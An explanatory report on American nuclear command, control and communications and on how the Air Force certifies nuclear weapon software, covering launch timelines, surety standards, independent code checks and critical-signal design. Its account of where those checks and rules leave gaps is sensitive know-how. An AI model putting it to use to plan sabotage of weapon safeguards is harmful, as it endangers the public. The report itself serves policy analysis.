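# High-assurance software and AI in nuclear command and control

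## Nuclear command, control and communications, and the software in it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that warn a government of a nuclear attack, support its decision to use nuclear weapons and carry the order to the crews who would fire them. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a projected cost of $154 billion to maintain and modernise them from 2025 to 2034. Much of the equipment is old, and its last large upgrade came in the 1980s. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces how the system grew piece by piece, often as separate military services added parts for their own needs.

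Nuclear command, control and communications systems rely heavily on software to detect missile launches in satellite data, combine reports from different sensors, encode launch orders and give missiles their targets. An error in this software could help start a nuclear war, so developers seek high assurance: strong evidence, such as independent analysis or mathematical proof, that a program does what its specification requires and nothing else. The specification defines exactly what the program must and must not do. High-assurance software should reduce the risk of accidental escalation, meaning a move towards nuclear use that no responsible leader would have chosen with correct information. Its overall effect on that risk is debatable, however, because a program can meet its specification and still pass on a wrong report, and leaders who trust their systems may be readier to act on them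 quickly.

A traditional program follows rules written by a programmer and is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. A simple example is an alarm that sounds whenever a heat reading passes a fixed level. A learned model, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Northrop Grumman was developing software of this kind for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks.

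### From the first sighting to the launch

Much of the official procedure is secret. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, reconstructed it minute by minute for an attack by missiles launched from Russia.

About a minute after a missile launch, an American infrared satellite detects the hot plume from the rocket engines and sends the data to the ground. The data goes to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is in charge of US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that signal-processing programs first search the data for signs of a missile launch, and that the system automatically generates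 an alert when a reading, such as heat, passes a preset threshold.

By the fourth minute, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America. Blair lists the possible answers as no, medium or high confidence. At this stage, software in the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines readings from satellites, radars and detectors of nuclear explosions. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, describes how analysts then interpret the result and consider the international situation when judging whether a warning is real.

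The main protection against error is a rule that two independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radars, must both show the attack. Knight-Boyle (2025) estimates in *All the King's Weapons* that ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland first see the missiles about ten minutes after launch, but in Blair's timeline the president hears of the threat between minute four and minute nine. Saltini and colleagues write that no alert goes out until two kinds of sensor agree, which is hard to reconcile with Blair's timeline unless the rule applies to the finished assessment and not the first telephone call. Chambers and colleagues write that a signal must meet the rule to count as a viable threat, which allows that reading. Either way, Knight-Boyle points out that a president could order a launch before the radars have reported.

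The Pentagon command centre then sets up a conference, reaching the president through the White House Military Office and connecting whichever senior advisers it can find. At about minute nine, the head of Strategic Command takes roughly a minute to brief the president on the threat and the options for response. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the president needs nobody's agreement. Software tracks which forces are ready and displays the options with their likely consequences. Once the radars pick up the missiles, between minutes ten and fifteen, computers also update the forecast of where the warheads will land. In 2019, a president in the most hurried cases would still have received most of this information by voice or video call. Chambers and colleagues reported that the Air Force was leading work on a better visual aid.

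Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. Blair allows up to seven minutes, from minute ten to minute seventeen. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, puts it at two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm the attack and launch missiles in response. These figures are all for an attack by land-based missiles that take about thirty minutes to arrive. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could take half as long. In a slower crisis, Chambers and colleagues expect that the president might have hours or days.

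To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon centre then turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message. Knight-Boyle describes this as an encrypted text of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, codes to prove that the order is genuine and codes to unlock the weapons. Software composes the message from prepared formats, so sending it takes one minute according to Knight-Boyle and up to two according to Blair.

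Launch crews receive the message within seconds and compare its codes with those in their locked safe. Crews of land-based missiles enter the plan's number into their launch computers, which retarget the missiles from the open ocean, where they point in peacetime. The crews unlock the missiles with the codes in the message and turn their keys together at the appointed time. These missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives. Submarines need about fifteen minutes according to Knight-Boyle, or twelve according to Lewis in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*. In Blair's timeline, the last land-based missiles launch at minute twenty-seven, just as the first Russian warheads explode on American soil. Nobody can recall a missile or disarm it in flight.

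### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing in those few minutes, after the enemy has launched but before any warhead has landed. The US government calls it "launch under attack". The practice exists because of missiles in fixed silos. The United States keeps about 400 of them, according to *Modernizing U.S. Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Deptula, LaPlante and Haddick, 2019). Bombers can take off and submarines can hide, but a silo cannot move. A president who believes an attack will destroy the missiles must fire them or risk losing them. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, wrote that firing them in time requires early detection, a quick presidential decision and rapid action by the commanders of the forces.

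Analysts disagree about how much the United States depends on launch on warning. Blair (2007) argued that both the American and Russian systems are geared to it, and likened the process to "going to war by checklist". Chambers and colleagues answer that successive administrations have kept the option while planning not to rely on it, since submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. They still favor keeping the option, because an attacker who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to strike. Defenders of the current posture add, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, that nothing requires a president to launch.

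These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Blair was writing about what the machinery is ready to do, and Chambers and colleagues about what presidents intend to do with it. For software, the readiness matters more, and it has lasted. According to the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), the alert status of the Minuteman force did not change when the Cold War ended. As long as launch on warning remains an option, people may have only minutes to catch a wrong output from a warning computer.

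### Always and never

American planners want the whole system to ensure that nuclear weapons *always* work when the president orders their use and *never* launch or explode otherwise. Cortino and Murphy describe these two demands as opposed, as do Deptula and colleagues, and the launch procedure makes it fairly clear why. Every lock, code and extra person that blocks a wrongful launch is one more thing that can fail when a rightful order arrives. For instance, the unlock codes are sent with the order, so crews lose both if an attack garbles the message. Spare routes for the order have the reverse effect. Knight-Boyle notes that the Navy's E-6B aircraft can launch the land-based missiles if the ground control centres are out of action. This makes a rightful launch more reliable, but it also gives the designers another path to guard against misuse.

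The voting rule for land-based missiles is a compromise between preventing unauthorized launches and ensuring that ordered launches happen. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty missiles, and a launch needs the votes of two crews. If one vote were enough, a single crew with the right codes could fire. Requiring all five votes would let one dead or unwilling crew prevent a launch that the president had ordered.

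Safety and effectiveness do not always conflict. Chambers and colleagues judge that "one-point safe" warheads made accidents less likely and the weapons more effective. In these warheads, an explosion at a single point in the conventional explosive will not set off a nuclear one. For a program that checks orders, though, the trade-off is hard to avoid, because the stricter it is about damaged or doubtful messages, the more likely it is to reject a genuine order.

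### Four different failures

People often run together four failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

An accidental detonation is a weapon exploding when nobody has ordered it, for example in a fire or a crash. Designers deal with this risk mostly in the weapon itself. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States has given up liquid-fuelled land-based missiles and relies less on sensitive explosives than it did. An accidental detonation could kill a great many people, but it would lead to war only if someone mistook it for an enemy strike.

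An unauthorised launch is a launch without a valid order from the president. Codes, locks and the need for several people guard against it, and Knight-Boyle rates the chance of an unintended launch as extremely low. Human error can still produce something that looks like an order. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command sent on a practice launch order as a real one, though he gave no date and did not say how anyone caught the mistake.

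In a launch on a false warning, the president gives a genuine order, the codes match and the missiles launch as designed, but the reported attack is not happening. The locks cannot prevent this because they check only that the order is genuine. False warnings have occurred, but Chambers and colleagues note that staff identified every one before it came to a presidential decision on using weapons. They consider a massive launch against no real threat extremely unlikely. Knight-Boyle is less reassured, because warning can never be certain and people might find a false alarm much harder to dismiss during a crisis.

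The remaining failure is a valid order that does not get through. This does not start a war by itself, but it leaves a country under attack unable to retaliate, and fear of it may affect what leaders do. In January 1961, as Deptula and colleagues recount, Pentagon analysts told the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that just 35 Soviet missiles would have a 90 percent chance of killing the government's top leaders and destroying the command system. A president who believes this has a reason to fire early, while orders can still reach the crews, a pressure that Chambers and colleagues name explicitly. An enemy who believes the same has a reason to strike first. Only an unauthorised launch or a launch on a false warning directly starts a war by mistake, but a command system that looks fragile makes a president more likely to act on a false warning.

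### Other countries' systems

Nearly all of this detail concerns the United States. Saltini and colleagues cover several other nuclear states in one paragraph. Russia's system, like the American one, dates from the Cold War and links hundreds of installations under a single decision-maker. China's is much simpler and can adopt new technology faster because it has no Cold War hardware to work around. Blair's claim about launch on warning also covers Russia, which inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating even if the leadership is dead.

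Britain and France do not appear in that comparison. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that both have adopted versions of the American commitment to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use, but those policy statements do not describe their equipment. These accounts do not show how Russia, China, Britain or France writes or checks its nuclear software, so findings about American software may not apply to theirs.

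## The safety rules for nuclear weapon software and who checks the code

The United States checks nuclear weapon software as part of nuclear surety, its official term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. Four short standards apply to every American nuclear weapon. A Pentagon manual sets out procedures for meeting them, and each armed service adds technical requirements for the weapons it operates. The Air Force publishes its software requirements, including the rules on who may see the test plans, so outsiders can see in some detail how it checks the software.

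### The four surety standards

The standards date from 1960. Until the end of 2024 they stood in Directive 3150.02, from the Department of Defense (2013). They call for "positive measures", a term that covers design features, safeguards and procedures, to:

1. prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear explosion in an accident or after a crew jettisons it;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without a war order or direction from a competent authority;
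3. prevent a weapon from arming, launching or releasing inadvertently, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones;
4. ensure that weapons have adequate security.

"Prevent" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which puts the standards into practice, defines it as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not occur.

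The standards, like the locks and codes on the weapons, do not rule out a launch on a false warning, because the president's order would be genuine.

In December 2024 the Pentagon replaced the directive with an instruction of the same number, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). Its new fourth standard covers unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means" that could lead to the loss or unauthorised launch of a weapon. In *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the Pentagon official Deborah Rosenblum said that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The Pentagon attributed the revision to the military's growing reliance on digital technology as it replaces Cold War equipment. The new wording did not take effect at once, because the instruction delays changes to the standards until the Pentagon has issued new implementing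 rules and the services have revised their own.

### Who certifies what

Under the Pentagon's manual, each military department certifies its own weapon systems. The programme manager is responsible for designing, analysing and testing the system, including its software. An independent organisation reviews the evidence, and the department then certifies the equipment or sends it back. Any later change that could weaken surety requires recertification.

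A separate panel, the Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group, reviews each weapon system as a whole at least every five years. Its members are officers and officials who had no direct responsibility for designing or producing that system. They can recommend that operations stop, and they can draft rules that keep a system in service despite a vulnerability they have identified.

The Air Force divides its technical requirements between two manuals. Manual 91-118, amended by the Department of the Air Force (2023), covers hardware. One of its rules is that no single operator of a ground-launched missile should be able to transmit the signal that authorises and launches it. Manual 91-119, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (Department of the Air Force, 2020), applies to ordinary programs and to logic that engineers write as code and then build into chips, because both are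 open to many of the same threats.

Hardware certification covers the design, and the Air Force Safety Center does not have to confirm that the manufactured parts match it. Certification goes further for the most sensitive software, where reviewers are supposed to examine the delivered program itself.

The Air Force need not change a working system just because the criteria have become stricter. When developers modify old certified software and cannot feasibly meet current standards, they may follow the standard under which it was first developed. The software manual mentions one such standard, DoD-STD-2167A, which dates from 1988. Certified software therefore does not necessarily meet all of today's rules.

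Two other agencies also certify software, so different parts of the code in one weapon system may have been certified by three agencies. The National Security Agency, which makes codes and encryption for the government, certifies the software in the keys, codes and algorithms it supplies. The Department of Energy, which designs and builds the warheads, certifies the software in its equipment. The Air Force requires no further design certificate for either agency's software if it runs in exactly the environment in which that agency qualified it, including the same processor type, clock speed, operating system and compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions). The environment must match because the same code can behave differently on another processor or when translated by another compiler. If the Air Force runs Energy Department software on hardware that the Air Force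 itself maintains and qualifies, it has to begin its own certification.

### Numerical limits on accidental detonation

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, sets the current numerical limits for new and refurbished weapons. In normal conditions, before a weapon receives the signals that enable it, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident or other abnormal conditions, the limit is one in a million per event. For one-point safety, the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT.

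The Pentagon's manual has the same three figures and adds looser ones for later stages. After launch, but before the final arming signal, the limit for a warhead is one in ten thousand. For a bomb that has received its prearming signal, the limit is one in a thousand for a detonation that would endanger the aircraft carrying it.

These limits are strict. If 5,000 weapons each just met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance of any of them detonating by accident in normal conditions would be about one in 200,000 over their lifetimes.

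Engineers can defend figures like these for hardware because they can measure how often parts fail and combine the results. If three independent safety devices each fail in one accident out of a thousand, all three will fail together in about one accident out of a billion. Software fails because of design errors rather than wear. When conditions trigger an error, every copy of the program fails in the same way, so a second computer running the same program is not an independent barrier.

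Testing cannot easily supply the missing number. If a program fails with probability *p* on each run, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5 percent only when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million runs without a failure. For one in a billion they need three billion, which would take 95 years at one run per second. The tests would also have to resemble real use, including accidents and wars that nobody has experienced. A failure rate does not apply to sabotage at all, because the saboteur chooses when the failure happens.

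The limits, as worded, also leave out much of the danger from software. They cover malfunctions in the weapon's own components and assume that the weapon receives only specified signals, such as those for monitoring. They would not count a detonation caused by a computer outside the warhead sending a correctly formed arming signal at the wrong moment.

For its own work on nuclear explosives, the Energy Department also requires two independent measures against every credible chain of events that could end in an unintended detonation, so that the second stops it if the first fails. This rule does not depend on a probability. A companion order, the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), deals mainly with malicious acts. The Air Force's software checks depend on who examines the code, what they look for and how independent they are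 of the people who wrote it, and they do not set a failure rate either.

### Three levels of checking

The Nuclear Weapons Safety Branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides which check a program needs, based largely on how close the program comes to a critical signal. A critical signal is an action or message that helps activate or safely disable a function that readies a nuclear weapon for use. One example is the safing command, which returns a weapon to a safe state.

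The strictest check is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA). The Department of the Air Force says it should apply to any component that starts, validates or has an impact on a critical signal. A component has an impact if its design lets it interpret the signal, or if it could alter the signal in a way that wrongly activates a weapon function or stops the weapon from returning to a safe state. A device that only relays an encrypted message has no impact in this sense. A harmless program still needs an NSCCA if it shares unprotected memory with a critical one, because an error in the first could corrupt the second. Software that guards a weapon system without human involvement also needs one, unless another approved agency has certified it.

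An NSCCA team has to show that the software does what it should and nothing else. The team also looks for deliberate sabotage, whereas the people doing the other two checks assume that any fault is accidental. When developers modify a certified program that needs an NSCCA, the team must examine every component that exchanges data with it, because a small change can disturb a critical signal somewhere else.

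The middle level is the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), in which an independent team confirms that the software meets the safety requirements. It is the usual check for:

- software that passes targeting data around an aircraft or missile;
- much of the software in test equipment;
- custom-built components that pass on critical signals without affecting them;
- security systems that work together with a human guard.

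Navigation software normally needs an NSATE too, except in a weapon system that combines two independent sources, such as radar and inertial navigation. The program that merges the two readings would then most likely need the stricter NSCCA, because an error there could give the weapon the wrong location even if both sources were accurate.

Nuclear safety regression testing is the lightest check. It applies only to updates that do not change the nuclear code and that the safety branch has concluded are unlikely to affect nuclear functions. The developers can do it with their own tools. They rerun all the tests showing that critical signals operate only with authorisation, that safing commands always work, and that the updated software still exchanges data properly with the critical software. The branch can also require this testing when small changes across several releases might together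 affect a critical signal.

The manual presents these triggers as guidelines, so the branch has some discretion. A programme that cannot meet a requirement can also apply for a deviation.

### Keeping the checkers independent

For both an NSCCA and an NSATE, the checking organisation must be independent of the developer in its management, finances and technical work. The checker and the developer cannot belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, they may not share a manager below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency.

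Developers may not take on a former checker for the same programme until three years have passed, or the length of the latest software release cycle if that is longer. The former checker may still work for the same contractor on something else. The ban appears intended to protect the tests, because a developer who knows exactly what the checkers look for can write code that passes without being safe, and a saboteur could hide a flaw where nobody will look. Everyone on the checking team signs a nondisclosure agreement, and the team may not give the developers its plans or methods. The team should also write its fault reports so that the developers cannot work out which test found the problem.

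An NSATE team may borrow the developers' test procedures but cannot give back improved versions, while an NSCCA team must write its own procedures for finding sabotage and unintended behaviour. Both teams get their software tools from the original suppliers wherever possible, since a copy from the developer could contain a hidden change. The NSCCA team must also protect its own work from sabotage and keep records that nobody can forge. If the checkers find something that looks deliberate, they report it directly to the safety branch.

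The checkers are independent of the code's developers, but less so of the programme office, the part of the Air Force that buys the weapon system. This office designates the developer and also chooses the checkers, subject to the safety branch's approval. Because the office needs the code finished, this creates a conflict of interest. The branch can veto the choice of checkers and receives their final report directly, which reduces the conflict but does not remove it.

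### Comparing the code bit for bit

Checkers read the source code that programmers write, but a weapon runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. A developer could show the checkers clean source code and deliver a program built from different source code. To catch this, an NSCCA or NSATE should end with a bit-for-bit comparison.

The team recompiles the source code it has examined, using its own copy of the tools the developer used, and compares the result with the program the developer delivered. Where necessary, it disassembles the files, turning the machine instructions back into a form people can read. If the two programs match, the delivered one almost certainly came from the code the team examined. A mismatch may be harmless, since some compilers insert details such as the time of compilation, but the team has to explain it.

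This comparison cannot find a flaw in the source code, because the flaw would appear in both versions. It would also miss a malicious change in the compiler if the supplier had sent everyone the same corrupted compiler. The Department of the Air Force recommends the comparison but does not require it, since it writes that teams "should" make the comparison and uses "shall" for mandatory requirements.

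### Warning software and the limits of the rules

The software manual covers any program that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. It also covers certain test equipment, programs that control essential systems in weapon facilities, and software that exchanges data with any of these. It does not list early-warning software. The manual applies to the Space Force, which operates the warning satellites, but whether it covers a program depends on what the program does to a weapon, not on which service runs it.

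The Pentagon's rules have a similar boundary. The Department of Defense defines a nuclear weapon system as the weapon, its means of delivery and the associated equipment, facilities, procedures and people. The definition does not mention satellites or radars that watch for an attack.

Some Pentagon rules address how a launch could happen by accident. The old Department of Defense safety manual (1996) called for an "inadvertent launch analysis" of each weapon system or launch platform, to examine how technical faults, human errors, natural events or some combination of them could cause an unforeseen launch. Analysts usually used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could produce it, or probability estimates. They covered missiles, bombs, launch platforms, control systems and support systems, and updated the analysis when the weapon system changed.

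The requirement is almost word for word the same in the current manual, which the Pentagon last amended in May 2021. The review panels use the results to judge whether a system meets the third surety standard. A companion study, the unauthorised launch analysis, covers people who deliberately launch before a war order. Neither study covers a launch on a false warning, which would be both intentional and validly ordered.

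The 2024 instruction refers to a separate, classified directive, S-5210.81, for the safety of nuclear command and control. That directive may impose strict checks on warning software, but the public cannot tell. The instruction also makes the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for reporting on tests of how well nuclear command and control systems would survive in contested conditions. Such tests can show that a system keeps working under attack, but that does not establish that its warnings are correct.

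The public rules are strictest about software that could launch a weapon without an order, and they contain no comparable check on warning software that could lead a president to order a launch. It is reasonable to argue that warning software needs less strict rules because it informs people, who can doubt its warnings and compare them with data from other sensors, whereas launch software acts on weapons. The Air Force reasons this way about software for planning aircraft missions, which needs no nuclear safety certificate because an operator later enters the targeting data into the weapon system and so confirms it. The argument is weaker for launch on warning, because an operator can check a target against a plan, but a president with a few minutes to decide has little to go on except the warning itself.

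### The 2025 rewrite

In June 2025 the Air Force began to rewrite the software manual. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes a three-day meeting of more than 80 weapons safety experts, including people from industry and other parts of government. They wanted to improve the safety criteria and give weapon programmes more flexibility. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who led the Air Force's weapons safety division, told them that his team would help get systems into service "without slowing you down". According to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the meeting took place at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, and publication was expected later that year.

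The new edition seems to have missed that date. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the 2020 edition, as amended in August 2022, so that text was very probably still in force. The delay may also have held up the new fourth surety standard. If the Pentagon's revised wording takes effect only when the services update their rules, the explicit protection against digital access probably did not yet apply to Air Force software by mid-2026. The existing manual already requires checks for sabotage, which narrows the gap.

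### The Navy and Britain

The Air Force's software manual does not bind the Navy, whose submarines carry many of the country's nuclear warheads. The Navy works under the same four standards and the same Pentagon manual, so it too must certify its software, arrange independent analysis and study how an inadvertent or unauthorised launch could occur. But each military department writes its own certification criteria. The three-year ban, the hidden tests and the bit-for-bit comparison are Air Force rules, and the Navy may not check submarine software in the same way.

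Britain's Ministry of Defence has two standards that cover some of the same subjects but were not written specifically for nuclear weapons. Defence Standard 00-56 covers safety management for military systems of all kinds, and 00-55 covers their software and programmable electronics. Under 00-56, a contractor must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This lets the contractor choose its methods more freely than the Air Force does, although the first version of 00-55, in 1991, required mathematical methods for the most critical software. The two standards do not show how Britain checks the software on its nuclear-armed submarines.

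## Human intent and critical signals in the code

Testers can check that a launch command works by sending one. The US Air Force does this about twice a year with its Minuteman missiles, according to Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*. In September 2026 a crew aboard a Navy E-6B aircraft sent test commands to launch sites in Montana, and the test ran as far as the signal that would ignite a missile's first stage. Showing that a missile will never receive that signal without an order is much harder, because testers would have to try every fault, mistake and act of sabotage that might produce it.

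Air Force Manual 91-119, the software manual, breaks "never without authority" into many narrow rules about the code. Nearly every mandatory rule comes with a statement of what the checkers should prove. For example, developers may not store the signal that prearms a weapon (the first, reversible step towards using it) in a directly usable form. A checker can search the source code and configuration files for that signal.

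### What counts as a critical signal

The Department of the Air Force lists seven types of critical signal, which help to activate or disable a weapon's critical functions (those that ready it for use):

- authorise: a crew enters a code into a permissive action link, which is an electronic lock on the weapon, or into a similar device;
- prearm: a crew gives its first consent at the start of a nuclear mission, and can still take it back;
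- launch: the rocket motors of a ground-launched missile start;
- release: the weapon separates from an aircraft;
- arm: the weapon becomes ready to fire as soon as its fuze gives the signal;
- navigation validation: the system confirms the target's location before it enables the fuze;
- safing command: the system prevents launch or release, or disables the weapon so that it cannot detonate.

Critical signals must begin with human intent, meaning an authorised person's action, such as pressing a button or entering a code. The term covers the act, not the reasons for it. Only the safing command can begin without such an action. The manual treats the intent behind this command as implicit, so software may send it on its own when it detects a dangerous failure.

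Software can make a weapon unsafe by producing or passing on a signal that nobody authorised, or by failing to produce or pass on a safing command.

### From the cockpit to the bomb

The programme office must trace every critical signal from the human act to the weapon function. The trace lists each component on the way, the effect that component could have on the signal and whatever protects the signal. The Air Force's software and hardware manuals together give a rough idea of how a prearm signal travels from an aircraft's crew to a bomb:

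1. The crew gives prearm consent. On an aircraft with several crew members, different people must operate physically separate controls, unless someone has set the aircraft up for one-person use before take-off.
2. The software assembles the prearm signal, which it may not do until an operator has acted.
3. A small routine with no other purpose checks the state of the system and all other preconditions. If a check fails, it sends nothing and alerts the crew.
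4. The signal crosses the aircraft's data lines, perhaps through devices that convert it from one digital form to another.
5. The receiving software checks the message down to the individual bits and then erases its own copy.
6. A strong link, which is a safety device in the bomb, opens only if the signal matches the pattern it needs.
7. The sending software overwrites the signal in its memory with an unrelated value.

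Strong links keep energy away from the detonators. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares a missile warhead's firing system to a vault with two doors, an electrical shutter and a magnetic one. Each strong link needs its own unique signal. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) explains that the signal should communicate an intent to detonate in a way that neither normal conditions nor a wide range of accidents are likely to imitate. One published example is a sequence of 24 events, each of one of two kinds, which a random sequence would match about once in 17 million tries.

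The other approach is to build critical parts that respond to electrical energy and keep that energy away from them. According to the Department of the Air Force, the safety of a weapon built this way depends on the barriers that block the energy. Many current systems use coded signals or combine the two approaches.

A prearmed bomb can arm only after the system receives a positive indication that the bomb has separated completely from the aircraft. The crew can reverse the prearming until release.

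### Why a relay counts as harmless

If the devices in step four only relay an encrypted signal, they have no impact on it in the Air Force's sense. Without the key, a device cannot turn another message into a valid prearm signal, and if it garbles a genuine one, the receiver's checks will reject the result. The device can stop the weapon from prearming, but it cannot prearm the weapon by itself. This is why relaying alone does not trigger an NSCCA, the strictest check.

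This reasoning depends heavily on the receiver. Encryption alone would not stop a device from recording a valid message and resending it later, so the receiver must also be able to recognise old messages. The manual requires message formats that a malicious actor cannot fake and calls for receivers that can verify where a signal came from.

The reasoning also fails for safing commands, because encryption cannot stop a relay from blocking one and leaving the weapon in a dangerous state. The manual therefore classes as nuclear-critical any software that could prevent the transmission of a safing command.

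The Air Force concentrates its checks in a similar way for Minuteman data. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) describes one program that builds the database of launch-site information and another that verifies it. Only the verifying program has nuclear certification. An error in the uncertified program should do no harm if the certified one catches it. The programs that run the launch consoles and control the missile in flight are on the list of critical components.

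### Two actions to fire, one to stop

Software must receive two distinct human affirmations, through controls that an operator cannot trigger by accident, before it issues the final signal to launch or release a weapon. Prearming and authorising count as two, as do prearming and launching. An authorisation code that the crew enters before the mission starts does not count.

This rule allows the software to issue the final signal by itself once it has both affirmations, so a computer could choose the moment of release. The rule also does not require two people, since one operator could give both affirmations. Other rules provide that protection. Under the hardware manual, for instance, no two independent human errors or unauthorised acts may be enough to authorise, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon before authorised nuclear actions begin.

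The software must treat a single human action as enough to withdraw intent. It must then cancel the critical signals it has already issued and return to its earlier state before anything irreversible happens. This is possible only until launch or release. On an aircraft, losing prearm consent also pauses any release in progress, and the crew must consent again before it can continue. With land-based missiles, every launch control centre must be able to block an unauthorised critical signal.

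The manual advises against designs that go ahead unless someone objects, such as a system that automatically prearms a weapon unless the operator activates a switch. Such a system would treat an absent, confused or injured operator as consenting. The manual says only that designers "should" avoid this, but its mandatory ban on assembling the prearm signal without an operator's action rules out the example.

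The default is reversed for safing commands. The software must try to send one whenever it recognises a relevant failure or the withdrawal of intent, even if the weapon is about to lose power. Safing commands go ahead of all other messages in every queue. The hardware manual forbids designers of land-based missile systems from treating the absence of an "arm" signal as a "safe" signal.

### Failure to launch and failure to stop

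The same software crash can be a reliability fault or a safety fault, depending on when it happens. If a crew gives prearm consent and the software fails to pass it on, the weapon stays safe, and the Air Force classes the failure as a reliability fault. If the software crashes after passing on the consent, the crew may be unable to withdraw it, which is a safety fault. By the same logic, how fast software handles critical signals is not a safety concern, except for safing commands.

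The software manual also states that none of its requirements will make a weapon system less reliable, which is hard to accept. When software detects a serious fault from which it cannot recover, it must stop all critical signals and return to a safe state. During an authorised launch, this rule would block a legitimate order, even if the fault was a false alarm. Many of the manual's other rules prevent crashes, so they may well improve reliability overall, but where safety and reliability conflict, its rules put safety first.

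Designers can reduce the danger from a crash with a "keep alive" device, a small processor or programmable chip between the main computer and the critical function. The main computer keeps sending the device a message to show that the computer is still working. If the messages stop for a set length of time, for example because the program has frozen or a cable has been cut, the device deactivates all the critical functions.

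The main computer may run an operating system and hardware drivers whose reliability is difficult to establish. The main advantage of the small device is that safety depends less on this software and more on a component simple enough to check thoroughly. The manual offers the device as an option for prearm consent and authorisation. It cannot replace other monitoring, because a faulty computer might keep sending keep-alive messages while failing to act on the crew's attempt to withdraw consent. Every processor that runs nuclear-critical software must also have a hardware watchdog timer to help detect failures.

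### Bit patterns that resist errors

Inside a computer, a critical signal is a string of ones and zeros. The simplest record of whether a weapon is prearmed would be a single bit, with 0 for safe and 1 for prearmed, but a faulty memory cell or a stray particle could flip that bit and make the record false.

The manual requires more complicated patterns for critical signals, commands and the recorded state of the system. A pattern may not be all ones or all zeros, and the software may not use the same pattern for two types of data. Within each type, developers must maximise the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions in which two patterns differ. They must also avoid complements, which are patterns that differ in every position. An error in two bits must never produce another valid pattern.

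Suppose a developer chooses 00101101 for "safe" and 10010110 for "prearmed". These patterns differ in six of the eight positions and are not complements, so they qualify. A strict checker might require seven differences, the most that two eight-bit patterns can have without being complements. The rule excludes the pair 00101101 and 11010010 because they differ in all eight positions.

Suppose each bit has a probability *p* of one in a million of flipping, independently of the others. Turning "safe" into "prearmed" requires six particular bits to flip and the other two to stay the same, which has a probability of *p*^6 × (1 − *p*)^2, or about 10^-36. A one-bit flag would flip with a probability of 10^-6. On these assumptions, the longer pattern makes a false "prearmed" reading 10^30 times less likely.

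Adding values reduces the possible distance between them. If the developer needs three or four eight-bit patterns, they cannot all be more than five bits apart, and the probability for a pair at that distance rises to about 10^-30. The manual lets developers get more bits by treating several variables, such as two 32-bit variables, as one.

The 10^-36 estimate is unrealistic because it assumes independent errors, and a single cause can change many bits at once. A power surge or a fire might scramble a whole section of memory. A programming error might copy the "prearmed" value into the wrong place without any bit flipping by accident. If a fault fills the eight bits at random, the "prearmed" pattern has a 1 in 256 chance of appearing, however many bits differ between the two patterns. Even if the chance of such a fault were only one in a billion, the chance of a false "prearmed" reading would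 be about four in a trillion, more than 10^24 times the estimate for independent errors.

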